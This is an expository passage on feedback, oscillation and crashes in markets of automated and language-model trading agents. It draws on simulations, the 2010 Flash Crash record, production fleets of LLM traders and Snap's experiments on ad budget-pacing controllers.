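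The table also allows a rough estimate of $\delta$. If the price closes a fraction $\delta\lambda$ of the gap each round, the two jumps, of $20 and $30, together add $0.5/(\delta\lambda)$ to the average error over 100 rounds. If the jumps caused all the mispricing, $\delta$ was 0.25, 0.24 and 0.21 for the three models. These estimates roughly agree, as expected for markets with the same rules. If noisy signals or limits on cash caused some of the mispricing, the true value was somewhat higher.

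These markets therefore show little about instability. When language models make up only a share $s$ of the traders, the gain is $\delta s\lambda$, because the noise traders' orders average out. In a thin market with a $\delta$ of 1.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would cause no overshoot at a share of 40 per cent, shrinking swings at 60 per cent and growing swings at 100 per cent. As with several learners forecasting one outcome, a trial with few language-model traders could look calm even if a market full of them would be unstable.

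Delay would lower the thresholds. If traders acted on prices one round old, overshoot would begin at a gain of 0.25, near the bottom of the 0.24 to 0.38 range estimated for these markets.

Correlation also matters more near the limit. If the remainders are independent from round to round, the first section's formula for chasing noise applies to their shared part. At a $\lambda$ of 1.51, raising $\delta$ from 0.25 to 1.2 multiplies the price variance from this part by about 41, with no change in the traders' behaviour.

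### When everyone reads the same wrong information

The benefit of more model traders disappeared when all of them read the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only model traders, the average mispricing was five to seven times that in a market with only noise traders. With neutral commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards its true value. With the misleading commentary, 68 per cent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent from Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent from Sonnet 4.6 did so. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times.

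This failure can occur without oscillation. Suppose the true value is $120 and all the traders believe it is $90. With a gain below 1, they bring the price smoothly to $90 and hold it there, so the loop is stable at the wrong price. As in the heater experiments, the average error alone would not be enough to tell this steady error from an oscillation.

Mixing models may not help here either. Ross and colleagues argue that mixing removes errors specific to one model family but not errors that come from shared information. They did not test this in the market, where each run used a single model family.

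### Markets that really do oscillate

An older model without learning shows how traders can fall into a cycle. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014) simulated market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell. Each one limits how many shares it holds. If the limit is 100, it never offers to buy enough to bring its holdings above 99, so it stays within the limit as long as its count of those holdings is accurate.

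When trade confirmations arrive two steps late, a market maker keeps buying based on an old count and exceeds its limit. It then sells 100 shares at once, sees no change in its recorded stock, and sells another 100. The buyer is another market maker whose confirmations are also late. With a limit of 100 shares, their recorded stocks change as follows, with negative numbers showing shares owed.

| Step | Market maker A | Market maker B | What happens |
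|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98 | 198 | B is over its limit and sells to A |
| 4 | 2 | 98 | Both are within their limits, but another sale is unconfirmed |
| 6 | 102 | −2 | A is over its limit and sells to B |
| 10 | 2 | 98 | Another sale is again unconfirmed |
| 12 | −98 | 198 | The cycle starts again |

An outside seller has to start the cycle, but the cycle then continues without one. The market makers lose money on each of these sales. They make the same mistake as the beer-game manager who ignores goods on order, and counting unconfirmed trades would prevent the double sale. Clack and colleagues also found oscillation among four market makers with different limits and order sizes, so the traders don't have to be identical. The oscillation is in their stock, and its effect on the price depends on the other orders available.

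Language models have produced oscillating prices in a simpler setting. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 periods. In one version the forecasts pushed the price the other way, as when farmers who expect high prices grow more and cause a glut:

$$p_t = \frac{20}{21}\,(123 - \bar p_t^{\,e}) + \text{noise},$$

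where $\bar p_t^{\,e}$ is the average forecast. The price is steady at 60. If everyone simply forecasts the last price, each deviation is 95 per cent of the one before, with the opposite sign. That is a gain of 1.95, just under the limit of 2, and the swings take about 14 periods to halve. Half-steps, which damped the clinic's forecasts, would almost remove a deviation in one period.

People usually reached the steady price within ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they shrank. GPT-4's prices settled when its prompt included its last three rounds of reasoning but not when it included only the most recent round, even though it had the full price history in both cases. The models date from 2023 and were already old when the results appeared.

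When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reversed the feedback so that high forecasts raised the price, GPT-3.5 traders instead produced a long rise in price followed by a long fall. With GPT-4 traders, the price soon settled slightly above 60.

### Crashes in one direction

A market can crash and recover without oscillating, because the recovery need not set off another crash. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulated a market with slow traders and fast ones that became active only after large price moves. On average, each run had 8.8 crashes in which prices fell by at least 5 per cent and quickly recovered. These crashes occurred when fast traders happened to be concentrated among the sellers, and there were none in simulations without fast traders.

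*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests whether language-model agents would deepen a crash they did not start. The simulated asset has a fixed value of $100, and "value traders" buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below that. When a large seller unloads 220,000 shares in five minutes, the price falls by 9.2 per cent, about as far as in the US Flash Crash of 2010.

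Wang and Saxena measured how three models responded to price changes, then gave simulated agents the same response probabilities. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every 240 seconds, at staggered times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often sold everything after a sharp fall if its position had already lost money. With 400 agents based on it, the price fell by 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent without them. With agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the price fell by only 10.8 per cent. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which never traded on price changes alone, had no effect.

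Arithmetic explains most of the result. The large seller sells 733 shares per second, which the value traders absorb only when the price is $9.2 too low. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each over 240 seconds, they add 500 shares per second and lower the price by a further $6.25.

| Agents | Seconds between decisions | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 12.3% | 13.8% |
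| 400 | 240 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

Faster agents make the crash worse because they sell the same shares in less time. The selling stops when the agents run out of shares, and the value traders then bring the price back. Their gain is between 0.03 and 0.16 per second, far too low for the price to overshoot. The market crashes once and does not cycle because feedback is positive only during the fall, and the negative feedback during the recovery is well damped.

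### Halts and loss limits

Wang and Saxena added two guardrails that work without waiting for the language model. An automatic halt blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price drop. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position. Either one removed the agents' effect on the crash.

| Condition, with 400 DeepSeek-based agents | Deepest fall |
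|---|---|
| No guardrail | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 9.2% |
| Trading pause modelled on US exchange rules | 12.9% |
| Decision intervals that vary from 60 to 600 seconds | 13.3% |
| A mix of the three models | 12.8% |

The loss limit has to halt the agent without selling its shares. When the limit sold the shares instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, so they sold too. A limit meant to protect an individual investor can therefore create positive feedback that causes heavy losses across the market.

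The halt sometimes interrupts ordinary trading because the agents' own orders trigger it. It stopped the DeepSeek-based agents 0.6 times per calm hour and the Gemini-based agents, which buy after small price falls, 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

The complete recovery partly reflects the design of the market. The value traders know the true value, never run out of money and keep buying throughout the crash. In a real market, some buyers might be agents too, and the same halt would stop them. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Wang and Saxena based the probabilities on only nine answers per market state. When they resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek-based agents mostly ranged from 15.8 to 18.1 per cent.

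### What identical agents hide

Tests with copies of one model can miss instability that arises when different models trade together. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six agents, in which high forecasts raise the price and the asset's true value is 60. Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, sometimes with prices close to the cap of 1,000. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or near 60.

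A further experiment combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading with their own copies. Across 50 runs with the same line-up, about half produced a bubble, some after 25 calm periods. In 10 per cent of runs the price stayed volatile throughout, typically with several bubbles. Results therefore varied widely between runs, whereas markets of identical agents had given consistent results for all but one of the 15 models.

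GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash behaved differently depending on which models they traded with. Among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which follows trends, both stopped forecasting 60 and began to follow the trend. GPT-5 mini did so cautiously, which made bubbles form more slowly. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned more than GPT-5 mini, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. Some of the newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, recognised the classic experiment behind this market, so their stable behaviour when trading with copies of themselves may come partly from memory.

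Saxena and colleagues tested only one such mixture of six models, so the one-half figure does not apply to markets in general. A mixture also made the crash milder in Wang and Saxena's market, where agents followed fixed probabilities and could not adapt to each other.

Simulated order books have a similar limitation. They contain only the kinds of trader that a researcher put there, so they cannot show whether other firms would step in or withdraw during a crash, or whether owners would switch their agents off. They also cannot show how many real traders use the same model or how far their orders move the price. Those two quantities set the feedback gain, which determines whether a market of such agents would settle, oscillate or diverge.

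## Trading records from real markets

Records of real trading include everyone who took part, which simulations do not, but real trading cannot be rerun with one trader removed. The best-documented case of feedback between automated traders is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Records of language-model traders are much newer, and the largest covers several thousand agents in 2026.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

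The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, then worth about $50,000. A mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. According to a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify each account to reconstruct the trading in *The Flash Crash*.

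| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The program starts selling |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, and their combined holdings change by about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The price is down 5.1% since 2:32, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| 3:08 | The price has risen 6.4% from its low |

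By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Its pacing rule created positive feedback. When a fast trader bought a contract and soon resold it, the resale added to the volume from which the program calculated its next sales. As a simplification that appears in neither account, suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading in total, and other trading adds a steady $B$ contracts per minute. The volume in minute $n$ is then

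$$V_n = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{n-1} .$$

Volume settles at 1.8 times $B$ if $m$ is 5, and at 10 times $B$ if $m$ is 10. If $m$ is above 11.1, volume grows without limit.

Nobody has measured $m$. Kirilenko and colleagues report that trading volume was about 14 times the size of the sell program, but a similar ratio would appear without any feedback, because when a program keeps its sales to 9 per cent of volume, total volume is always about 11 times those sales.

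The fast traders were the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. In the seconds before the pause, they accounted for 49 per cent of trading, and the whole market traded at nearly 40 times its average rate over the previous three days. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. Under its rule, the program could respond to 27,000 extra contracts of volume by selling up to 2,400 more contracts in the following minute. But that minute began with the pause, so the last burst of trading could have added only to selling during the recovery. If the rule deepened the fall, it did so by responding to volume from earlier minutes.

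Passing contracts back and forth resembles the cycle between two simulated market makers in the previous section, but the published data cannot confirm a limit cycle. Kirilenko and colleagues had to group accounts for confidentiality, so their figures don't show whether any one account switched between buying and selling at regular intervals. The price fell and recovered only once, so it doesn't show a repeating cycle either.

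### The five-second pause

The pause was an exchange safeguard that triggers when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant 6 index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

Selling continued after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues compared traders who had mainly sold by the end of the day with those who had mainly bought.

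| | Net sales by sellers | Net purchases by buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall, 13 minutes | 83,599 | 49,665 |
| Recovery, 23 minutes | 110,177 | 110,369 |

During the fall, the sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. Other traders had to absorb the difference, and the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. During the recovery, the buyers bought almost exactly as many contracts as the sellers sold. The price therefore recovered because buying increased, even though heavy selling continued.

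It is less certain that the pause brought the buyers back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund became increasingly late as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned when the labels showed which ones were old. The late reports may instead have been a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not rule out that the pause was needed before the labels could be corrected.

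An automatic halt also protected the simulated market in the previous section. The researchers could run that same crash without the halt, but the 2010 record offers no such comparison.

### How far did fast traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious about causes with each version of *The Flash Crash*. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. The 2014 version says the fast traders contributed by trading ahead of slower participants. In the final version, accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2016, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe how holdings and prices moved together and report that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, but they draw no causal conclusion.

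The pattern was a form of positive feedback over a few seconds. On the three days before the crash, the fast traders as a group bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than in a second when it did not move. They tended to reverse these trades 10 to 20 seconds later. A statistical test found no significant change in this relationship during the fall, although a moderate change could go undetected in 13 minutes of data.

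An unchanged policy can do more damage when the market changes. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The market would have absorbed them easily on an ordinary morning, but this was nearly twice the number of buy orders left when trading stopped. In the terms used for the simulated markets, the loop had a higher gain because each order moved the price much more, even though the traders behaved the same way.

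Other accounts give fast traders a smaller role. The regulators' report emphasises the large sell program and a market that was already short of buyers. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, a statement on that report, that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he did not intend to trade. Aldrich and colleagues examined all the orders at millisecond resolution and found that such orders, placed far from the current price, were almost unrelated to later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

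### From hand-written rules to learned agents

The selling program followed a rule that people wrote, and the other algorithms of 2010 also long predate language-model traders. A learned agent would have the same pacing problem. If it sells in proportion to volume, and its own sales raise volume, it can speed up without anyone having written a faster rule. A cap on contracts per minute would prevent this, but a limit on the agent's share of the market would not, because the selling program already had such a limit, set at 9 per cent.

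The change in price impact also matters for testing because a policy that is safe in a busy market could amplify a price fall when buyers are scarce.

The speed of the crash applies less well to language-model agents. The price reached its low in 13 minutes, and the most intense trading lasted about 15 seconds. An agent that decides every five minutes would have made two or three decisions during the fall. Such agents are better suited to trading in a slower decline, or to setting limits for the faster algorithms that make the trades.

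### Two fleets of language-model traders

DX Research Group, which operates trading agents, published the record of two fleets in September 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that users configured with written instructions and sliders for settings such as risk and trading frequency.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
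| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 accounts, called vaults | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Assets | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated |
| Time between decisions | About 5 minutes | 15 minutes to 4 hours |

Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people trade largely as a joke or a gamble. Perpetual futures track the price of an asset and have no expiry date.

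The two fleets had different feedback loops. In DX Terminal Pro, purchases changed real prices, which the other agents then read. In DXAP, an agent's trades affected its own account and so its next decision, but most were paper trades, which could not move the market or set off a price oscillation or a crash.

DXAP agents tended to buy assets that had just risen in price. Their entries followed a rise of more than 0.75 per cent in an hour 2.46 times as often as they would have if timed at random. On average, the price rose by 1.37 per cent in the four hours before an entry and fell by 0.07 per cent in the four hours after, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. In DX Terminal Pro, entries after larger rises did slightly worse than entries after smaller ones.

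These agents acted on a movement that didn't predict the next one. In a market with real money, the same habit can also create positive feedback. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a memecoin called FEET within one hour. Their purchases would have raised its price and made it look more attractive to the next agent. But every vault ran the same model, so they could also have reached the same decision independently, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

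### Borrowing the same amount in calm and volatile markets

Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money a trader has put up for it. At a leverage of 5, a price move of 1 per cent changes that stake by 5 per cent. If losses use up most of the stake, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

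| Group | Typical hourly move | Typical hourly change in stake at 5× | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 1.5% | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Most volatile | 1.75% | 8.8% | 4.3% | −0.98% |

An agent would have had to lower its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The risk slider affected leverage far more than market conditions did, so this result reflects the software and its settings at least as much as the model. Asking the agents to calculate their distance from liquidation did not help. Agents that stated the distance chose the same leverage as the others, and exchanges liquidated 5.8 per cent of their positions, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others.

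Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11 per cent of the positions but had 62 per cent of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose these settings themselves, so those who wanted frequent trading may also have asked for riskier trades.

The median return was −0.15 per cent for positions held for less than an hour and 0.23 per cent for those held for at least 24 hours. A short holding time can be the result of a loss, because agents often close losing positions and liquidation ends positions early. The difference therefore does not show that holding positions longer would have improved returns.

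### What counts as a cluster of selling?

DX Terminal Pro recorded 3,878 "sell cascades", which Barton and colleagues define as at least ten vaults selling within ten minutes. This is a low threshold, because ten vaults are only 0.3 per cent of the fleet, and the fleet made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. If half were sales, the fleet would average about 50 sales every ten minutes, so a period with only ten would be quiet.

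The count also exceeds the 3,024 ten-minute periods in 21 days, so the periods must overlap or each coin must be counted separately. A single coin would average about four sales every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time would be more unusual. Even then, busy hours would produce many clusters without any agent reacting to another's sale. Barton and colleagues also found that 92.9 per cent of trades occurred in five-minute periods with both buying and selling.

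One episode looks more like a rush to sell. Agents sold a coin called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. To show that this was feedback, an analyst would need evidence that each sale made further sales more likely, after accounting for news and for the price changes that all the agents saw.

### Fixed exit orders

A fixed exit order closes a position automatically at a preset loss or gain. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results of the DXAP positions as if each had carried a 2 per cent loss limit and a 4 per cent profit target. The average result improved by 0.39 per cent per position, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.57 per cent. The average improvement is roughly $20 on a typical position of about $5,000.

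About 60 per cent of the gain came from avoiding the 205 liquidations. Excluding those positions, the gain was 17 basis points, barely distinguishable from zero. None of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet profitable.

A fixed exit works like a deadband between its two limits. The calculation doesn't show how agents would respond if every position had such orders. For instance, they might buy again immediately after each exit and pay more fees.

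The calculation also assumes that an exit does not move the price, which is reasonable for one small account but not for a large fleet that holds the same asset. Fixed exits can protect each account and still make a shared fall worse. During the Flash Crash, falling prices triggered many private investors' loss limits, and the resulting sales pushed some shares down further because few buyers remained. Loss limits had the same effect in the previous section's simulated market.

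### Different answers to the same question

In June 2026, DX Research Group replayed recorded situations to several models. In one test, the group removed the option to do nothing and asked each model three times, for each of 280 situations, which asset to trade and in which direction. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of situations, and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in about 90 to 95 per cent.

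This inconsistency is run-to-run variation, not oscillation. Each repetition started from the same fixed information, and the first answer did not change the model's input for the second, so there was no closed loop.

One way to gauge the inconsistency is to suppose that a model chooses at random among $k$ equally likely options, so the chance that three answers agree is $1/k^2$. The Qwen results would then correspond to three or four options, and the Claude result to a little over one. The Qwen models may therefore have had a short list of favourites, even though they almost never gave the same answer all three times.

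Changing the choice had no measurable cost on average in the replays, because the chosen trades ranked close to the middle of the available ones, as random choices would. A model with real skill at choosing could lose money by being inconsistent. A separate test of 416 situations that allowed the models to do nothing also found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

Inconsistent decisions can still cause overtrading in a live account. If an agent switches from one asset to another and back an hour later, its trading record will look like chattering even if neither the market nor its own trades caused the switches. In a supply chain, such differences between runs grew as they passed from firm to firm. A trading agent can prevent needless switches with switching hysteresis, by keeping its present position unless the alternative looks better by more than the cost of the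 trade.

### Turnover and fees

Turnover is the amount an agent trades relative to the money it manages. Its cost depends on the fee and on how often the agent may act, and both differ greatly between trading records and benchmarks.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on recorded US stock prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent chose among 56 stocks after every fifth trading day. A trade cost 0.05 per cent, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap and a charge for large orders.

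The table shows what an agent would pay in three weeks if it replaced its entire portfolio once a day, or as often as the rules allowed. The figures exclude price changes and, for Wang's benchmark, the two extra charges.

| Setting | Fee per trade | Cost of selling one asset and buying another | Cost over three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX Terminal Pro | 2.3% | 4.5% | 62% |
| DXAP | 0.055% | 0.11% | 2.3% |
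| Wang's benchmark | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.3% |

The same habit of switching would ruin an account in DX Terminal Pro but barely affect the result in Wang's benchmark, where the agent gets only three chances to trade over the same period. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would overtrade in a live system that acts every few minutes.

DX Terminal Pro agents traded in about 4 per cent of their decisions, or around four times a day per vault, and usually moved only part of their money. The fleet paid roughly $460,000 in fees on about $20 million of volume. In DXAP, the fleet lost $217,000 up to 26 July and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees explain less than a third of the losses. These figures understate the cost of real trading, because the paper accounts always traded at the displayed price and never paid the regular funding charges on perpetual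 futures.

Wang found that no agent in 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run per model could easily reflect chance.

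Telling GPT-5.6 Luna in a single instruction to keep 30 per cent in cash in uncertain markets had a much clearer effect. Its share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. As in DXAP, the limits people set changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than anything it inferred from the market.

Benchmarks can also hide the delay between a news report and the first price at which an agent could trade on it. Wang tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the test matched news to prices by calendar date, which let it trade at a closing price set before some of the news came out. With correct timing, it lost 0.07 per cent. Both versions used recorded prices that the agent's trades could not change, so such a benchmark cannot test feedback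 through the market.

### What can a record without a control group establish?

A trading record can show that something happened and how large it was. It can show, without a control group, that DXAP agents used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets, or that the fast traders of 2010 exchanged 27,000 contracts while their holdings barely changed. But claims about causes require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

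Aldrich and colleagues compared the 2010 Flash Crash with 9 August 2011, another day of heavy trading and anxious markets. The price followed a similar path over the same hour on both days, except for the sudden fall and recovery in 2010. This suggests that stress and heavy message traffic alone do not produce a crash, but the two days differed in many other ways. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms that were running in 2010, and the CFTC closed academic access to its trading data after the first results appeared.

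Barton and colleagues compare DXAP with human traders on the same exchange. Over four days, 41 per cent of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50 per cent of the human traders' trades. The human traders came from a leaderboard and chose their own assets and risks, so they are a benchmark rather than a control group. The difference could come from the model, the software, the users' settings or the selection of traders.

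Chance differences were large too. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, and starting the same strategy 15 minutes earlier or later turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. Trades on the same day share market conditions, so Barton and colleagues treated each day as one observation. Treating every position as independent would have made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. They also withdrew three of their earlier findings, which is a reason to take their checks seriously. However, the company that ran the agents chose what to measure and publish.

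The strongest causal evidence in the agents' trading record comes from which assets DXAP displayed to them. It showed the three assets that had risen most, but not the fourth. The third and fourth were otherwise similar, yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. An operator could therefore reduce the buying of recent winners by changing what the agents see. The comparison does not show whether the agents would then make more money, or would chase whatever replaced those assets on the list.

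## Live experiments on advertising and recommendation platforms

An advertising or recommendation platform can run a new controller on part of its live traffic and the old one on the rest, which gives its engineers a comparison group that trading records usually lack. The clearest published case of oscillation in such a test comes from budget pacing, in which a controller scales an advertiser's bids so that spending follows a plan.

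### How pacing works

An advertiser with $240 to spend evenly over a day should spend about $10 an hour, but the number of users and the competing bids change all the time. Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, describe how Snap handles this. For each chance to show an ad, the system bids

$$\text{bid} = \lambda \times \text{maximum bid} \times p ,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the event the advertiser wants, such as a user seeing the ad. The multiplier $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A controller raises it when spending falls behind the plan and lowers it when spending runs ahead. Machine-learning models supply the predictions, but engineers wrote the rule that sets $\lambda$. Snap therefore tested a hand-designed controller acting on learned predictions, not a learned agent.

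Whether such a loop settles depends on how strongly spending responds to the bid. Hajiaghayi and Springer (2022), in *Analysis of a Learning Based Algorithm for Budget Pacing*, study a simple rule that multiplies the bid by the ratio of planned to actual spending. Variants of it run at two companies that they do not name. Suppose spending is proportional to the bid raised to the power $k$, so that a 1 per cent higher bid raises spending by about $k$ per cent. If the planned spending stays constant and $b^*$ is the right bid, then

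$$\ln\frac{b_{n+1}}{b^*} = (1-k)\,\ln\frac{b_n}{b^*} .$$

This is the one-variable loop without delay, with a gain of $k$ and the usual stability limit of 2. At $k = 2$, a bid 10 per cent too high makes spending 21 per cent too high. The rule then cuts the bid to 9 per cent too low, and the next correction raises it back to 10 per cent too high. In a simulation with $k = 2.3$ and a cap on spending, the bid oscillated until the campaign ended. Multiplying the bid by the square root of the ratio of target to actual spending, instead of by the ratio itself, would halve the gain.

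### Snap's live test

Snap's test, published in September 2025, used ads with small budgets and large audiences. Such an ad enters so many auctions that a slight change in $\lambda$ greatly alters its spending, so the loop has a high gain.

The production controller, which Snap already used, multiplied $\lambda$ by $1+\alpha$ when spending was too low and by $1-\alpha$ when it was too high. Within a small tolerance it left $\lambda$ alone. It also adjusted the step size $\alpha$ using a fluctuation factor, which divides the total movement of recent bids by their net movement:

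$$F = \frac{|x_2-x_1| + |x_3-x_2| + \dots + |x_n-x_{n-1}|}{|x_n-x_1|} .$$

If the values of $x$ are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the total and net movements are both 3, so $F = 1$. If they are 10, 13, 10, 12 and 11, the total movement is 9 and the net movement is 1, so $F = 9$. $F$ is 1 only if every change has the same direction. The controller increased its steps when $F$ was 1 and reduced them when $F$ passed a threshold.

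The factor detects fast reversals but can miss a slow swing. The values 10, 11, 12 and 13 might be a steady trend or the rising half of a long cycle. If the window is much shorter than the cycle, $F$ equals 1 most of the time, and the controller increases its steps when it should reduce them. A high value doesn't identify the cause, because reacting to noise also produces frequent reversals.

The new controller instead chose its step from the size of the error. With $E$ as the shortfall in spending, as a fraction of the plan, the rule was

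$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,\bigl(1 + s_j\,\operatorname{sgn}(E)\bigr),$$

where the step $s_j$ was larger for larger errors and $\lambda$ again stayed unchanged within a tolerance. Apparaju and colleagues call this a hysteresis controller. It has no separate thresholds for switching on and off, however, so it is closer to a deadband with several step sizes.

The experiment compared four variants with the production controller. Pacing error is the average gap between actual and planned spending, as a share of the plan, and volatility is the standard deviation of $\lambda$ divided by its mean.

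| Variant | Pacing error | Volatility of $\lambda$ | Cost of showing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped controller | +88% | +133% | +1.4% |
| Same, reading the average of 20 past cycles | +173% | +210% | +2.3% |
| Same, averaging its output over 10 cycles | +70% | −3% | −1.6% |
| Same, with smaller steps, once settled | −13% | −54% | −1.1% |

The plain stepped controller fell into a limit cycle in which spending surged above the plan, collapsed and surged again. A tolerance band can't prevent this if one step carries spending across the whole band. Suppose the band is 5 per cent either side of the plan, the smallest step is 2 per cent, and spending changes by 8 per cent for each 1 per cent change in $\lambda$. Each step then moves spending by about 16 per cent, so an ad that is 8 per cent under its plan jumps to 8 per cent over, then back, even without any delay. A step of 1 per cent would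 bring it back to its plan. Snap did not publish its thresholds or step sizes, so these figures are illustrative.

Averaging the readings made the problem worse because it added delay. Averaging 20 readings lowers the largest stable gain from 2 to 0.25, according to the filter formula given earlier. The resulting spending curve looked like a staircase, with late, coarse corrections.

Averaging the output worked better, but the comparison doesn't show that the output is the better place for a filter, because the output average covered 10 cycles instead of 20, and in a linear loop a filter adds the same delay wherever it sits. The multiplier was steadier, but spending still didn't match its plan. Although Apparaju and colleagues describe this variant's spending as close to the ideal, its pacing error was 70 per cent higher than in production.

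Only smaller steps improved both measures, but those figures describe ads that had already settled. Ads that were still adjusting took nearly half a day to settle and spent far too little in the meantime, a serious problem for a daily budget that the table does not show. Apparaju and colleagues suggest using large steps for large, lasting errors and small steps near the target, but had not yet tested this. They also do not report how many ads each test covered, how long it ran or any margin of error, so the ranking of the variants is less certain than the exact percentages make it seem.

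### Margins for quiet and busy auctions

A controller can be stable at one time of day and unstable at another. *Stability and Controllability of Revenue Systems via the Bode Approach* (Niu and Chen, 2025) uses frequency-response analysis to check for this before a live test. Chen did the work while at Snap, and Niu also worked on the experiment above.

The method calculates how much the loop amplifies and delays regular oscillations of different frequencies. At some frequency, the lag around the loop reaches half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the oscillation. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before an oscillation at that frequency sustained itself. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured as an angle.

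Niu and Chen estimated from past auctions how strongly spending responded to $\lambda$ at the busiest and quietest levels, then tried nine settings of a proportional-integral controller. With one setting, the gain could rise nearly tenfold at the quietest level before the loop became unstable, but at the busiest level it was already 36 per cent over the limit. A trial in quiet hours would not have revealed this instability. These margins imply a 13-fold difference in sensitivity, although the values listed for the two levels differ only eightfold.

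The analysis also sets a minimum speed at which the controller must respond. Spending was meant to follow the daily traffic pattern, which had no important component faster than one cycle in about three hours. A controller could therefore ignore much faster changes as noise and still keep up with traffic.

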